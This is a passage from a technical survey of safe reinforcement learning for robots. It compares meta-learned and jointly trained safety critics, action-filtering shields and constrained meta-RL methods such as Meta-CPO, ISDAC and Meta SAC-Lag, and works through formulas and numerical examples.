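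These results suggest that an outer loop for a safety critic is most likely to be worthwhile when the agent can't observe what has changed and the change makes a large difference to which actions are safe. If the agent can observe the change, or the same caution works everywhere, pooled pre-training is probably just as good. Another way to deal with a hidden change is to estimate it. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shield that infers the current dynamics from recent movements, so it doesn't have to average over possible dynamics.

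There is evidence against even this limited rule. *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (2023) trained policies to imitate behaviour in several versions of three simulated robots, including HalfCheetah, and then gave them between 1 and 50 examples from a new version. Pooling did better than meta-learning, although both used the same kind of data. Imitating an action differs from predicting a fall many steps later, and averaging may be so harmful to the critic because the critic depends on distant consequences. But the result is a reason not to assume that meta-learning works better whenever the environments are versions of the same robot.

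No later study seems to have repeated the comparison between a meta-learned safety critic and a pooled one, and MESA appeared only as a workshop paper. Research since then has mostly tested methods that adapt the policy. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) mentions MESA as earlier work, but its two gradient-based baselines were MAML with a penalty for violations and SafeMeta, which adapts the policy in one step designed to keep it safe. MAML with a penalty didn't become both safe and effective on any task. SafeMeta earned more reward on two simulated robots that had to run at unfamiliar speeds, but its violations didn't fall as it gained experience.

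This is evidence against the idea that a meta-learned starting point is enough to make a policy adapt safely. It is weaker evidence about MESA, which leaves the task policy out of the outer loop and has a recovery policy that can take over. Moeini and colleagues had no pooled baseline with a safety critic either, so their results can't show whether the outer loop itself caused the problem.

In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) planned to include three other methods that meta-learn a safe policy through gradient updates, including SafeMeta, in their comparison. They left all three out of the published version because they couldn't get satisfactory performance from any of them within the number of steps they allowed each method. They suspect that these methods need too much data.

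## Joint training in a single loop

Joint training in a single loop needs only one task and no logs, because the safety component learns from the same episodes as the policy. MESA, by contrast, needs logs from several robots before it can prepare a critic. SQRL trains its critic jointly with the policy in its first phase, to prepare for a later task. Ju and colleagues train their walking robot entirely this way.

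### What the critic predicts

After each round, the algorithm labels each recorded state 1 if the robot stayed up for the next $H$ steps and 0 if it fell. The critic learns to predict this label. In the experiments, $H=25$, or half a second, worked best.

SQRL's critic propagates its risk estimates backward one step at a time through the Bellman equation. Here, one recorded fall immediately labels every state in the preceding half second as unsafe, including the moment when the robot scuffed its foot. The drawback is that a state 26 steps before an inevitable fall lies outside this window and is labeled safe.

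A fall 20 steps after an unsafe state may have had some other cause. The critic's loss therefore gives an unsafe state 5% less weight for every step between it and the fall, so its weight is 0.36 at 20 steps. Another term in the loss penalizes sudden drops in the score while the robot is safe, so that the score falls gradually as danger approaches.

Ju and colleagues train five critics from different random starting weights. The shield averages the most pessimistic predictions and treats disagreement among the critics as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar.

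### The smallest change that satisfies the critic

The shield limits how fast the safety score may fall. Write $q_{\text{prev}}$ for the score at the previous step and $q$ for the score of the action that the robot is about to take. With the published settings, the rule is

$$q\;\ge\;q_{\text{prev}}-0.5\,(q_{\text{prev}}-0.5)$$

If the score is above 0.5, it may fall by at most half its distance to 0.5 in one step. It can go from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to 0.6, but it can't cross 0.5. If the score is below 0.5, the next action has to close at least half the distance, for example by raising it from 0.3 to at least 0.4.

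Suppose the previous score was 0.9 and the policy now proposes the action $u_0=(0.5,\,0.2)$, which scores 0.6. The rule requires 0.7, so the shortfall is 0.1. The shield computes the gradient $a$ of the score with respect to the action, which is the direction in which the score rises fastest. It then moves the action along $a$ just far enough to make up the shortfall:

$$u^*=u_0+\frac{\text{shortfall}}{\lVert a\rVert^2+\sigma^2/\lambda}\,a$$

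Here $\sigma$ is the disagreement among the five critics and $\lambda$ is a constant set to 1,000. If $a=(-0.4,\,0.3)$, then $\lVert a\rVert^2=0.25$ and the $\sigma$ term is too small to matter. The correction is $0.4\,a=(-0.16,\,0.12)$, and the robot executes $(0.34,\,0.32)$. Other actions would also reach 0.7, but all are further from the proposal.

The $\sigma$ term weakens the correction when the critics disagree. With $\sigma=0.3$ the term is 0.00009, so it matters only where the score hardly depends on the action. Without it, the shield would make a very large correction there for little gain in safety.

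The formula assumes that the score changes linearly near the proposal, which becomes less accurate as the correction grows. Evaluating a formula makes this filter faster than the many filters of its kind that have to solve an optimization problem at every step.

### Credit for the proposed or the executed action

When a filter replaces the policy's proposed action before the robot executes it, the designer has to choose which of the two actions the learning algorithm will make more or less likely.

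In this example, a robot faces a wall. Its policy chooses to drive forward with probability 0.6, brake with probability 0.1 and turn with probability 0.3. A filter replaces every choice to drive forward with braking. Turning earns a reward of 1 and braking earns 0, so the average reward is 0.3. The table shows the probabilities after one policy gradient step of size 1.

| | Forward | Brake | Turn |
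|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| After crediting the proposed action | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| After crediting the executed action | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

If the update credits the executed action, every failure counts against braking, although the policy rarely proposed it. The probability of going forward falls only because the probability of turning rises, and going forward becomes more likely relative to braking. The policy will therefore keep triggering the filter for longer.

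*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that, for stochastic policies in general, the gradient is unbiased if the update combines the probability of the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one. MLIN also credits the action the policy proposed. Gadipudi and colleagues instead got good results by learning from corrected actions, but their policies also learned to imitate the filter.

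Gros and colleagues found a different problem in Q-learning, which learns a value for every action and picks the best. If the best action is unsafe, the nearest safe action isn't necessarily the best safe one. They recommend choosing the safe action with the highest value instead of correcting the choice afterwards.

### Part of the environment or part of the policy

An engineer can treat the filter as part of the environment. The policy then proposes an action and the environment responds as usual, so the learning algorithm needs no changes. The filter can also be the last layer of the policy, so that gradients pass back through it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches for filters that pick the closest safe action, and prove that the best achievable return is the same for both.

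For stochastic policies trained with an estimate of each state's value, even the individual updates are identical, because both versions use the probability of the proposed action and a state's value doesn't depend on which action the algorithm records. The proof doesn't cover PPO, the algorithm that Ju and colleagues use, but PPO usually estimates the benefit of an action in the same way.

The versions differ for deterministic policies, which learn by following the slope of a learned action value. If the filter limits a robot's speed to 0.5, proposals of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 all become 0.5 and earn the same reward, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. When the filter is part of the environment, the action value is flat above 0.5. When the filter is part of the policy, its output stays at 0.5 as the proposal changes from 0.8 to 0.7, so the gradient through the filter is zero. In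 both cases, the policy gets no gradient that would move the proposal back into the safe range.

When actions have several dimensions, the shield cancels changes to the proposal only along the blocked direction. In the walking example, changing the proposal along $(-0.4,\,0.3)$ has almost no effect on what the robot does, while a change at right angles to it, along $(0.3,\,0.4)$, passes through in full.

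Aliasing does less harm when the filter is part of the environment than when it is part of the policy. In the environment version, a learned action value is never perfectly flat, and its errors can leave enough slope for the policy to keep improving. In the policy version, the zero gradient through the filter is exact, so there is no such slope. In tests on four control tasks with seven training runs each, the environment version did clearly better on three tasks, and several runs of the policy version never converged.

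The usual remedy is a penalty on the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. A proposal of 0.8 then receives a penalty of $0.09\,w$ and one of 0.6 a penalty of $0.01\,w$, where $w$ is a weight, so the proposal closer to being safe is penalized less. With such a term, the better of two policy versions matched or beat the penalized environment version on every task. It also took 3 to 12 times as long to compute, because the software had to differentiate through an optimization problem. Ju and colleagues' formula is meant to avoid such a problem.

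Their version of the remedy is an anticipation loss, the squared distance between the policy's average action and the shielded action. PPO's own gradient doesn't pass through the executed action, so in the published objective the policy benefits from a differentiable shield only through this loss. Markgraf and colleagues found that a loss of this kind, computed separately for each step, can bring proposals to the edge of the safe set but not inside it. A penalty that counts future interventions can move them inside. A walking policy trained with the anticipation loss may therefore settle on actions that the critic only just accepts, where a small critic error matters most.

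### The order of updates, and what the robot learned

After each round of walking, the algorithm updates the critics before the policy, so the anticipation loss uses the shield from the updated critics.

Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground while varying its physical properties. They then tested it on flat and uneven ground, with random errors in its actions and pushes twice as strong as in training. Their method had the highest success rates overall, ahead of plain PPO and of PPO with a learned filter that looks only one step ahead. They plot these rates without stating the values.

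They do report how early the critic warns of a fall. Under pushes on flat ground, the warning came 30.0 steps ahead on average, compared with 12.1 for a fall predictor called SafeFall. At 50 steps per second, that is 0.6 seconds instead of 0.24. On uneven ground, the figures were 24.8 and 16.8 steps. An average of 30 steps is longer than the 25-step window, so some warnings came in states that would be labelled safe in the critic's training data. The pessimistic averaging may cause these early warnings.

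The error rates are harder to interpret. On flat ground, the critic reportedly missed 8% of falls and raised a false alarm in 7% of safe episodes. Its accuracy should therefore be at least 92%, but the reported accuracy is 62%.

Ju and colleagues also compared windows of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps. With a window of one step, the shield missed falls that built up slowly. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, so the robot earned less reward. A window of 25 was the best compromise, but the appendix lists the setting as 5, so the window length is worth retesting when rebuilding the system.

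All these tests took place after training. Ju and colleagues don't report how often the robot fell while it was learning, and they didn't try their critic with pre-training. The results are good evidence that a jointly trained policy and shield can cope with disturbances, but they provide little evidence about whether joint training makes the learning itself safe.

### Two moving targets

In joint training, the critic's labels depend on how the current policy behaves, and the policy learns behind a shield that depends on the current critic. When the critic or the policy improves, the other becomes partly out of date.

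As with SQRL's mask, a critic that wrongly blocks an action gets little data that would correct it. The anticipation loss worsens this by also teaching the policy to stop proposing the action. If the untrained robot always fell after long strides, it may keep taking short steps even when it could manage long ones.

The shield also affects the critic's training data. Suppose the robot leans too far forward, but the shield corrects it every time and it never falls. The labels then mark leaning as safe, although only the correction prevented a fall. If the critic's score for leaning rises enough that the shield stops correcting it, the robot falls again. A critic that rates actions as well as states can avoid this if it learns from the executed action, because it can then distinguish leaning followed by a correction from leaning without one.

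As the policy improves, falls become rare, and a critic trained on recent data would lose the ability to recognize them. Ju and colleagues therefore keep the unsafe examples in a separate store and draw 80% of each training batch from it.

Drawing so many examples from that store changes how scores relate to real probabilities. Suppose 5% of states actually lead to a fall, but 80% of the training examples are unsafe. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a real chance of about 98.7% of staying up. If the policy improves until only 1% of states lead to a fall, the same score corresponds to 99.7%. (This calculation ignores the lower weight of early warnings and assumes that the stored examples come from the current policy.) Because the limit stays at 0.5, the shield becomes stricter as the robot becomes safer.

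SQRL's critic learns from recent episodes instead, so that old failures don't make it too pessimistic. Nobody seems to have compared the two choices in the same system.

### Fixed options remove one of the targets

The shield of Ascari and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it rates whole options, each with fixed behaviour. Their agent moves through a simulated city with four options, one for each compass direction, and each option takes it to the next intersection. The policy only chooses among these options, so the chance that "go north" ends safely doesn't depend on how often the policy chooses it. The critic therefore has a fixed target while the policy changes.

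Written rules, such as not entering a cell with a pedestrian in it, determine the probability that a single step is safe. The critic learns to combine these probabilities over a whole option. For example, an option of two steps with safety 0.9 and 0.8 has a safety of 0.72. The shield multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each option by the option's safety, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

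In a rare direct comparison, Ascari and colleagues tested the same critic with pre-training and with joint training. On one map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its last movement whatever it chose. Compared with a step-by-step shield, the pre-trained critic reduced violations by 98% and the jointly trained one by 75%, so joint training led to about twelve times as many violations as pre-training. On a larger map, the pre-trained critic allowed almost no violations, while the jointly trained one reduced them by 87% compared with an agent that used options without a shield.

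The agent learned the task in all these cases, so joint training reduced safety but not performance. Since the critic's target was fixed, most of the extra violations probably happened early, while the critic was still inaccurate. Joint training was also slower. On the larger map it took 156 seconds per 100,000 steps, compared with 104 for the pre-trained critic, although the second figure excludes the pre-training.

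### When safety and the task can be learned separately

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that joint training is unnecessary if a good enough filter already exists. Call an action safe if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. A perfect filter $\phi$ replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. The theorem has three parts:

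- Every policy that the agent tries during training is safe.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary reinforcement learning problems also converges behind the filter.
- If the learned policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return possible behind the filter, then the policy and filter together come within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

The main step of the proof is short. Since the filter's outputs are exactly the safe actions, choosing the best proposal amounts to choosing the best safe action:

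$$\max_{a}\,Q\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)\;=\;\max_{a\ \text{safe in}\ s}Q(s,a)$$

where $Q$ is the expected return after an action. The best possible return is therefore the same with the filter as under the safety constraint itself. The theorem also requires that every episode starts in a state from which the agent can stay safe, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and the filter don't change over time.

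The experiments used a simulated car with two tasks: driving to a goal past pillars, and circling quickly inside a walled square. Each method had five runs. The filter's fallback policy and safety critic trained first, for two million steps, and the task policies then trained for only 100,000 or 150,000 steps. One filter simulated up to 100 steps of the fallback policy before letting an action through, and it allowed no violations. The other used only the critic's estimate and allowed some violations, though fewer than the two baselines without a filter. Policies with either filter earned at least as much reward as the baselines.

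These results support sequential pre-training more than joint training. The violation counts start after the filter has been trained, and the perfect record required a simulator that could check each action in advance. A robot without an accurate model of its surroundings would have to use something like the second filter.

Only part of the theorem applies to an imperfect filter. If the filter is frozen, the policy still learns in an environment that doesn't change, so the convergence result holds. But the policy converges to the behavior that gets the most reward with the flawed filter. If the filter blocks an action that the task requires, the policy gets less reward. If it allows a dangerous shortcut with a high reward, a policy that only maximizes reward will learn to take it. So a policy behind a learned filter also needs an incentive to avoid danger, such as a penalty. The car had one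 because a violation ended the episode, which cut off further reward.

In joint training the filter also keeps changing, so the convergence result no longer applies. One practical response would be to train both together until the critic's predictions settle, then freeze the critic while the policy finishes learning. This would make the environment fixed again, but it would not restore the guarantee of safety.

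Adjusting the filter to the task can still be worthwhile. Suppose an obstacle stands between a robot and its goal. A controller designed without accounting for the filter pushes straight ahead, the filter cancels the forward movement, and the robot stays safe but never reaches the goal. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) optimize the controller and the filter's settings together to prevent this. In their simulated obstacle tests, joint optimization could remove such sticking points while keeping the robot within the safe set. Their method needs a known linear model of the system.

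This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares the result with the best safe policy of any form. Chen and colleagues use controllers whose output is a fixed linear function of the state. Such a controller can't plan a detour, so it needs the filter to get around the obstacle. A neural network trained behind the filter could probably learn the detour by itself.

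## Making the outer loop cheaper

Unlike single-loop training, an outer loop can prepare an agent for a whole family of tasks, so several groups have kept it and looked for ways to make it more efficient. Some no longer train a separate safety component. They build the constraint into the policy's own updates, so the outer loop produces a policy that is a safe starting point for each new task. Unlike an instinct network or a safety critic, this policy can't be used to keep another policy safe.

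### Differentiating through a constrained update

An early and expensive version of this idea is Meta-CPO. Cho and Sun (2023), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, replace the gradient step in MAML's inner loop with constrained policy optimization (CPO). This algorithm chooses each change to the weights, $x$, by solving a small optimization problem:

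$$\max_x\; g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\,x^\top Hx\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad b+a^\top x\le 0$$

$g$ is the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest, $a$ is the direction in which the expected cost rises fastest, and $b$ is the current cost minus the limit. The first condition keeps the new policy's behaviour close to the old one's, because $g$ and $a$ are reliable only near the old policy. The second keeps the predicted cost within the limit. If no change satisfies both, CPO drops the reward objective and only reduces the cost.

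The outer loop must compute how the weights after several such updates depend on the starting weights. This is harder than in MAML because each CPO update is the solution to a constrained optimization problem in which $g$, $a$ and $b$ all depend on the starting weights.

Suppose a policy has two weights that both start at 0. The reward rises fastest in the direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$, the expected cost equals the first weight, the cost limit is 0.3, and each update can have a length of at most 1. Without the cost limit, the new weights would be $(0.6,\,0.8)$. CPO stops the first weight at 0.3 and uses the rest of the update to increase the second, which gives $(0.3,\,0.954)$. If the first weight had started at 0.1, it would still end at 0.3, but reaching 0.3 would use less of the update, so the second weight would reach 0.980. The outer loop requires sensitivities like these for every weight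 and every inner update.

Cho and Sun compute the sensitivities with differentiable convex programming. The solution to CPO's problem must satisfy a set of equations, the KKT conditions, which balance the reward gradient against the two limits. Differentiating those equations gives a linear system for the sensitivities. The software solves one such system per inner update and multiplies the results along the chain of updates. Cho and Sun use five inner updates on each of five tasks, so one outer step requires solving 25 systems, in addition to the episodes that the agent collects before each update. The computation also needs second derivatives, as in MAML, because $g$ and $a$ are themselves gradients.

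The solver could handle only small networks. The layer sizes imply between 1,500 and 2,500 weights, at most a quarter as many as in MAML's small navigation policy. The solver also ruled out the usual efficient ways of computing with $H$, so Cho and Sun limited the change in the weights instead of the change in behaviour. They acknowledge that this can compromise CPO's guarantee of steady improvement, and used several inner updates to compensate.

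Meta-CPO's tests were harder than MLIN's, which reused the training goals. In one of three navigation tasks, a car earned reward for driving in circles while avoiding walls and hazards. It trained with 3 to 7 hazards and a cost limit of 10, then had to adapt to larger circles with 7 to 12 hazards and a limit of 5. Meta-CPO adapted within the limit in three training runs. Meta-CPO without constraints and CPO without meta-learning were unstable or broke the limit.

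The outer loop averages the constraint over the tasks, so an adapted policy can be unsafe on one task if it is safe enough on the others. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proved the first guarantees for safe meta-reinforcement learning, but these too bound the violations only on average over the tasks.

### Why the first-order shortcut fails at a constraint

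MAML's second derivatives are easy to avoid when there are no constraints. First-order MAML assumes that shifting the starting weights shifts the final weights by the same amount, which is nearly true when the inner step is small. Reptile, which also avoids second derivatives, trains on a task in the ordinary way and then moves the starting weights part of the way toward the result. According to *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement* (2024), first-order MAML loses very little performance, but such methods typically choose the starting weights without accounting for safety.

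The shortcut can be very inaccurate when the inner step has a hard limit. In the example with two weights, the shortcut's assumption implies that moving the first starting weight to 0.1 moves the result from $(0.3,\,0.954)$ to $(0.4,\,0.954)$, which breaks the limit. The correct result is $(0.3,\,0.980)$. The assumption fails in the direction that matters for safety, because CPO stops at the limit wherever it starts. Cho and Sun also rejected the existing shortcuts, on the grounds that they suit a penalty and not a hard constraint.

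### A formula for the adapted policy

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, choose an inner step whose solution they can write down. It sets the new action probabilities for a task $\tau$ directly:

$$\pi_\tau(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(f_\phi(s,a)+\frac1\eta\Big(A_\tau(s,a)-\sum_i u_i\,A_{c_i,\tau}(s,a)\Big)\Big)$$

The policy network with weights $\phi$ gives each action a score $f_\phi$, and these scores alone give the starting policy. The advantage $A_\tau$ is how much more reward an action brings than the policy's average in that state, and $A_{c_i,\tau}$ is the same for cost $i$. The multiplier $u_i$ sets how heavily that cost counts against reward. A larger $\eta$ makes the change from the starting policy smaller.

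Suppose a robot drives forward or turns with equal probability. Driving forward has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, while turning has −1 and −2. With $\eta=2$ and a price of 0, the probability of driving forward rises to 73%. With a price of 0.5 it stays at 50%, and with a price of 1 it falls to 27%. (In the full method, $\eta$ also rises with the price.)

The algorithm finds the right Lagrange multiplier by raising it while the predicted cost is above the limit and lowering it otherwise. Each constraint has one multiplier, however large the network is, whereas Meta-CPO's linear system has an unknown for every network weight.

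The formula also reduces the outer loop's computation because, unlike MAML's inner step, it contains only scores and advantages, with no gradient with respect to the weights. The outer loop therefore needs only first derivatives. The training is called Hessian-free because it doesn't need the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. The outer loop also evaluates the result of only one adaptation step, so it doesn't have to differentiate through a chain of updates.

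### What "safe at every step" requires

Xu and Zhu require the starting policy to meet the cost limits on every task in the distribution, not just on average. To achieve this, their training computes each safety update from the task on which the current policy exceeds the limit most, as Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) explain in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*.

Xu and Zhu prove that if the starting policy is safe and $\eta$ is large enough, the adapted policy is also safe and earns at least as much reward. The next step can then start from the adapted policy, so every policy the agent uses while adapting is safe. "Safe" here means only that the expected cost stays within the limit.

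The proof requires very small policy updates. With a discount of 0.99, the theorem sets $\eta$ to at least $198\,\alpha$ times the largest reward advantage, where $\alpha$ is a constant in the bound. If $\alpha$ is close to 1 and cost has no effect, an action that the policy chose 50% of the time can rise to at most 50.3% in one step. If an engineer picks a smaller $\eta$ to speed up learning, the proof no longer applies.

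The theorem also involves a choice between safety and reward. If the starting policy has to meet the limits exactly, all adapted policies are safe, but Xu and Zhu can compare their reward only with that of the best policy under stricter limits. If the starting policy may exceed the limits slightly, they can compare the reward with that of the best policy under the actual limits, but the adapted policies can also exceed those limits, by an amount that grows with the differences between the tasks.

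Ni and Kamgarpour add that the guarantee assumes the new task is known. In practice, the agent has to estimate the advantages from its own episodes, and underestimating the cost can lead to an unsafe step.

### What the speed-up measures

Xu and Zhu tested their method on three simulated walking or running robots (Half-Cheetah, Humanoid and Hopper) and three navigation tasks. They compared it with two constrained meta-learners, Meta-CPO and Meta-CRPO, and with MAML plus a penalty for cost. They measured the average reward and the highest cost on any test task, a stricter safety measure than average cost. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* reports better rewards, strict compliance with the limits, and up to 70% faster training and 50% faster testing than existing methods.

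If "70% faster" means 70% less time, training ran a little over three times as fast in the best case. But the training times are per iteration, so they don't measure how many iterations or episodes each method needs. The formula removes computation from each outer step, but the agent still has to gather experience on every task.

Moeini and colleagues seem to have tested this method independently, under the name SafeMeta, with less favourable results. Its violations didn't fall as it gained experience. Their robots had to run at speeds outside the training range, where the theorem doesn't guarantee that the starting policy is safe. That could explain the result, but real-world robots will probably face such tasks too.

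Xu and Zhu have also worked on reducing the amount of experience needed. The earlier *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Universal Policy Adaptation* (Xu and Zhu, 2024) has no safety constraints and makes several policy updates from a single round of data collection. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* is intended for physical robots, for which every episode takes real time. It combines an outer update that needs less data with a mask that makes unsafe actions very unlikely, much as SQRL's mask excludes them.

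### Violations in the simulator but not in the real world

Ni and Kamgarpour study the case where the agent doesn't know its new task. They allow unlimited violations during training in a simulator but none during real-world testing, when every policy the agent runs must keep its expected cost within the limit. The agent can try any action in any state in the simulator, but in the real world it can only run a policy from the start and record what happens.

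The training phase has three steps:

1. The algorithm samples many tasks and keeps a smaller set of representatives, chosen so that nearly every task from the distribution is close to one of them.
2. For each representative, it learns a nearly optimal policy and records the expected reward and cost.
3. It learns one more policy that is safe on all the representatives, with some margin. This safe policy usually earns less reward.

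In the test phase, the agent picks the stored policy with the highest predicted reward as its candidate. Because the candidate may be unsafe on the real task, the agent introduces it gradually. At the beginning of each episode, it runs the candidate with probability $\alpha$, which starts at 0, and the safe policy otherwise. As long as the observed rewards and costs match the predictions for this mixture, the agent raises $\alpha$ in stages until it uses the candidate almost all the time. If they don't match, it discards the candidate and tries the next one.

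The first increase has to be small enough to be safe even if the candidate is terrible. Ni and Kamgarpour scale the safety signal to lie between −1 and 1 at each step and count a discounted total below 0 as a violation. With a discount of 0.9, the total lies between −10 and 10. If the safe policy's total is 1, their rule gives $\alpha=1/(1+20)$, ignoring small error terms, so the candidate runs in about one episode in 21. Even if the candidate's total were −10, the mixture would average about 0.48, which is still safe.

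But that average includes an episode in which the agent follows a terrible policy from start to finish. This counts as safe exploration under the theorem because the mixture meets the limit in expectation. That may be acceptable for a cost that adds up slowly, such as wear on a motor, but not for a robot that must never fall. The safe policy is a separate component, as in SaGui, but it doesn't check individual actions and can't take over during an episode.

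### How much real-world experience the training saves

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture meets the limit, and that the agent finds a safe policy within about $\varepsilon$ of the best reward after a number of test episodes that grows as

$$\frac{C}{\xi^{2}\,\varepsilon^{2}\,(1-\gamma)^{5}}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. Here $\xi$ is the margin by which some policy can stay safe on all tasks, and $C$ is the number of representatives needed to cover most of the distribution. Halving the margin quadruples the number of episodes, because the agent has to raise $\alpha$ more cautiously. They also construct a family of tasks on which no algorithm can do substantially better.

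The best comparable method without a training phase needs a number of episodes that grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Meta-training therefore saves experience only if $C$ is small. The number $C$ depends on how close a representative has to be. The bound requires a distance of $\xi\,\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)^3$, which is 0.0001 for $\xi=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a discount of $\gamma=0.9$.

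Suppose the tasks differ in one parameter, spread evenly over a range of 0.5, and a change in the parameter changes the task by the same amount. Each representative covers an interval of 0.0002, so 2,500 are enough. Two such parameters would require about 6 million. The corresponding figure for learning without meta-training is about 96,000 for a grid of 49 cells and four actions. By these bounds, meta-training helps with one parameter but hurts with two, although a distribution concentrated on a few typical tasks would need fewer representatives. Ni and Kamgarpour also say that training offers little benefit when the tasks are spread evenly over many dimensions.

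The simulated phase can also be very large. The theorem holds with probability at least $1-26\delta-9\delta\ln C$, so a guarantee of about 90% with 2,500 representatives requires $\delta$ to be roughly 0.001. The algorithm's first batch would then contain $\ln^2(\delta)/\delta^2$, or about 48 million, tasks, and the algorithm compares every pair of them. Ni and Kamgarpour argue that experience in a simulator is easy to collect, but this would take a lot of computation for tasks as complex as walking.

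Ni and Kamgarpour's experiment avoided most of that work. It used a seven-by-seven grid in which the agent sometimes moves in a random direction. When random moves are rare, the best route is a short one between unsafe cells, but when they are common, a longer route along the edge is better. The tasks differed only in the amount of randomness, so comparing two tasks meant comparing two numbers. Ni and Kamgarpour could also compute the optimal policies exactly, and the safe policy was the optimal one for the highest level of randomness.

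On ten test tasks, all the methods stayed within the expected cost limit, including Xu and Zhu's, which started from the same safe policy. While learning, Ni and Kamgarpour's method lost about half as much reward as the best alternative. This supports the theory in a setting that fits it well, but nobody seems to have tried the method on a simulated robot.

### Giving the safety critic a belief about the task

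Li and colleagues return to a separate safety component that checks every action. Their method, ISDAC (Information Safety Dual Actor-Critic), operates in what they call the information space, which combines the physical state with the agent's belief about which task it faces.

Suppose a robot is about to turn a corner quickly on a floor that could be dry or icy. The turn is safe with probability 0.99 on a dry floor and 0.40 on ice. If the robot considers both equally likely, the turn is safe with probability 0.695. After a small slip, it might raise its probability of ice to 0.95, which lowers the probability of a safe turn to about 0.43. The robot is in the same position, but its new belief changes what it can safely do. A critic that observes only the position would have to output the same estimate before and after the slip. Pooled critics for robots with different dead joints had the same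 problem.

ISDAC's critic estimates the probability of staying safe until the episode ends, where the episode has a fixed chance of ending after each step. For one step it satisfies

$$Q_h=(1-\gamma_h)\,g+\gamma_h\,g\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_h'\big]$$

where $g$ is 1 in a safe state and 0 otherwise, $Q_h'$ is the estimate at the next step, and $1-\gamma_h$ is the chance of ending. If you subtract both sides from 1, you get the equation for SQRL's safety critic. The differences lie in what the critic observes and what it assumes about later actions. It receives the belief as an extra input, and it assumes that a separate safety policy, trained only to avoid violations, will act from the next step on.

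When the critic's estimate for a proposed action falls below a threshold, the safety policy acts instead, as in Recovery RL. The task policy also learns to propose actions whose estimates meet the threshold. Another network, the encoder, turns recent experience into a short list of numbers that is used in place of the belief.

The agent trains all these networks together on a distribution of tasks. On a new task the weights stay fixed, and only the encoder's output changes as the agent gathers experience. The outer loop therefore doesn't need to run inner weight updates or differentiate through them.

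Li and colleagues prove that their equations describe the correct safety probabilities when the agent updates its belief exactly. The practical version replaces the exact belief and the exact probabilities with neural networks, so the proofs don't guarantee that this version is safe.

ISDAC was tested on HalfCheetah in two settings, with three runs each. In the first, the robot had to run forward or backward as fast as it could without exceeding a speed of 6. In the second, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5, so it could not reach some targets safely. The tests used 100 training targets and 30 test targets. PEARL, which infers the task from experience but has no safety mechanism, earned high rewards but violated the speed limit many times. Adding a limit on expected cost to PEARL reduced the violations but left a substantial number. ISDAC had almost none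 and still earned competitive rewards.

These experiments barely test the main idea, though, because only the reward changed between tasks within each setting. The speed limit and the robot's body stayed the same, so the robot had to work out its task to know how fast to run, but not to know what was safe. A critic without the belief might have done just as well, and ISDAC's advantage could come from its safety filter, which neither baseline had. Robots with different dead joints, as in the MESA experiments, would have been a better test.

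### Learning only the safety threshold

Meta-learning can also be limited to a few settings. Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues (2024), in *Meta SAC-Lag*, tune just two numbers while the policy learns a single task: the safety threshold $\varepsilon$, and a setting that controls how much the policy explores. The method has a safety critic like SQRL's, but the critic doesn't block any actions. Its estimates only enter the policy's objective, as they also do when SQRL fine-tunes a policy:

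$$Q_r(s,a)-\nu\,\big(Q_c(s,a)-\varepsilon\big)\;+\;\text{a bonus for varied actions}$$

$Q_r$ is the expected return, $Q_c$ is the estimated risk, and $\nu$ is the weight on risk. As in SQRL, $\nu$ rises while the policy's risk exceeds the threshold. Normally an engineer has to choose the threshold, and a poor choice can lead to a poor policy.

Meta SAC-Lag makes an ordinary update to the safety penalty weight and the policy, then calculates how a slightly different safety threshold would have changed the updated policy. A higher threshold would have lowered the penalty weight, which would have made the policy take more risk. The algorithm traces this effect through a single update and adjusts the threshold. It then adjusts the exploration setting in a similar way, using its estimates of reward and risk from the starting states. Because the method tunes only these two numbers, it should add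 little computation to ordinary training.

The update rule moves the threshold in the direction that increases $\nu Q_c-Q_r$, while the policy is trained to decrease it. Suppose a slightly higher threshold would add 0.02 to the return and 0.01 to the risk. If the weight on risk, $\nu$, is 5, the added risk counts as 0.05, which is more than the added return, so the threshold rises. If $\nu$ is 1, the added risk counts as only 0.01, so the threshold falls.

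A high penalty weight usually means that the policy has been exceeding the threshold, so the rule in this example relaxes the threshold when the policy has trouble meeting it and tightens it when the policy meets it easily. This fits Honari and colleagues' statement that the threshold should reflect the policy's worst-case performance. The rule makes training smoother, but the threshold ends up describing the risk the policy can achieve rather than the risk the user will accept. If a certain level of risk is unacceptable, the user should also set a fixed upper limit.

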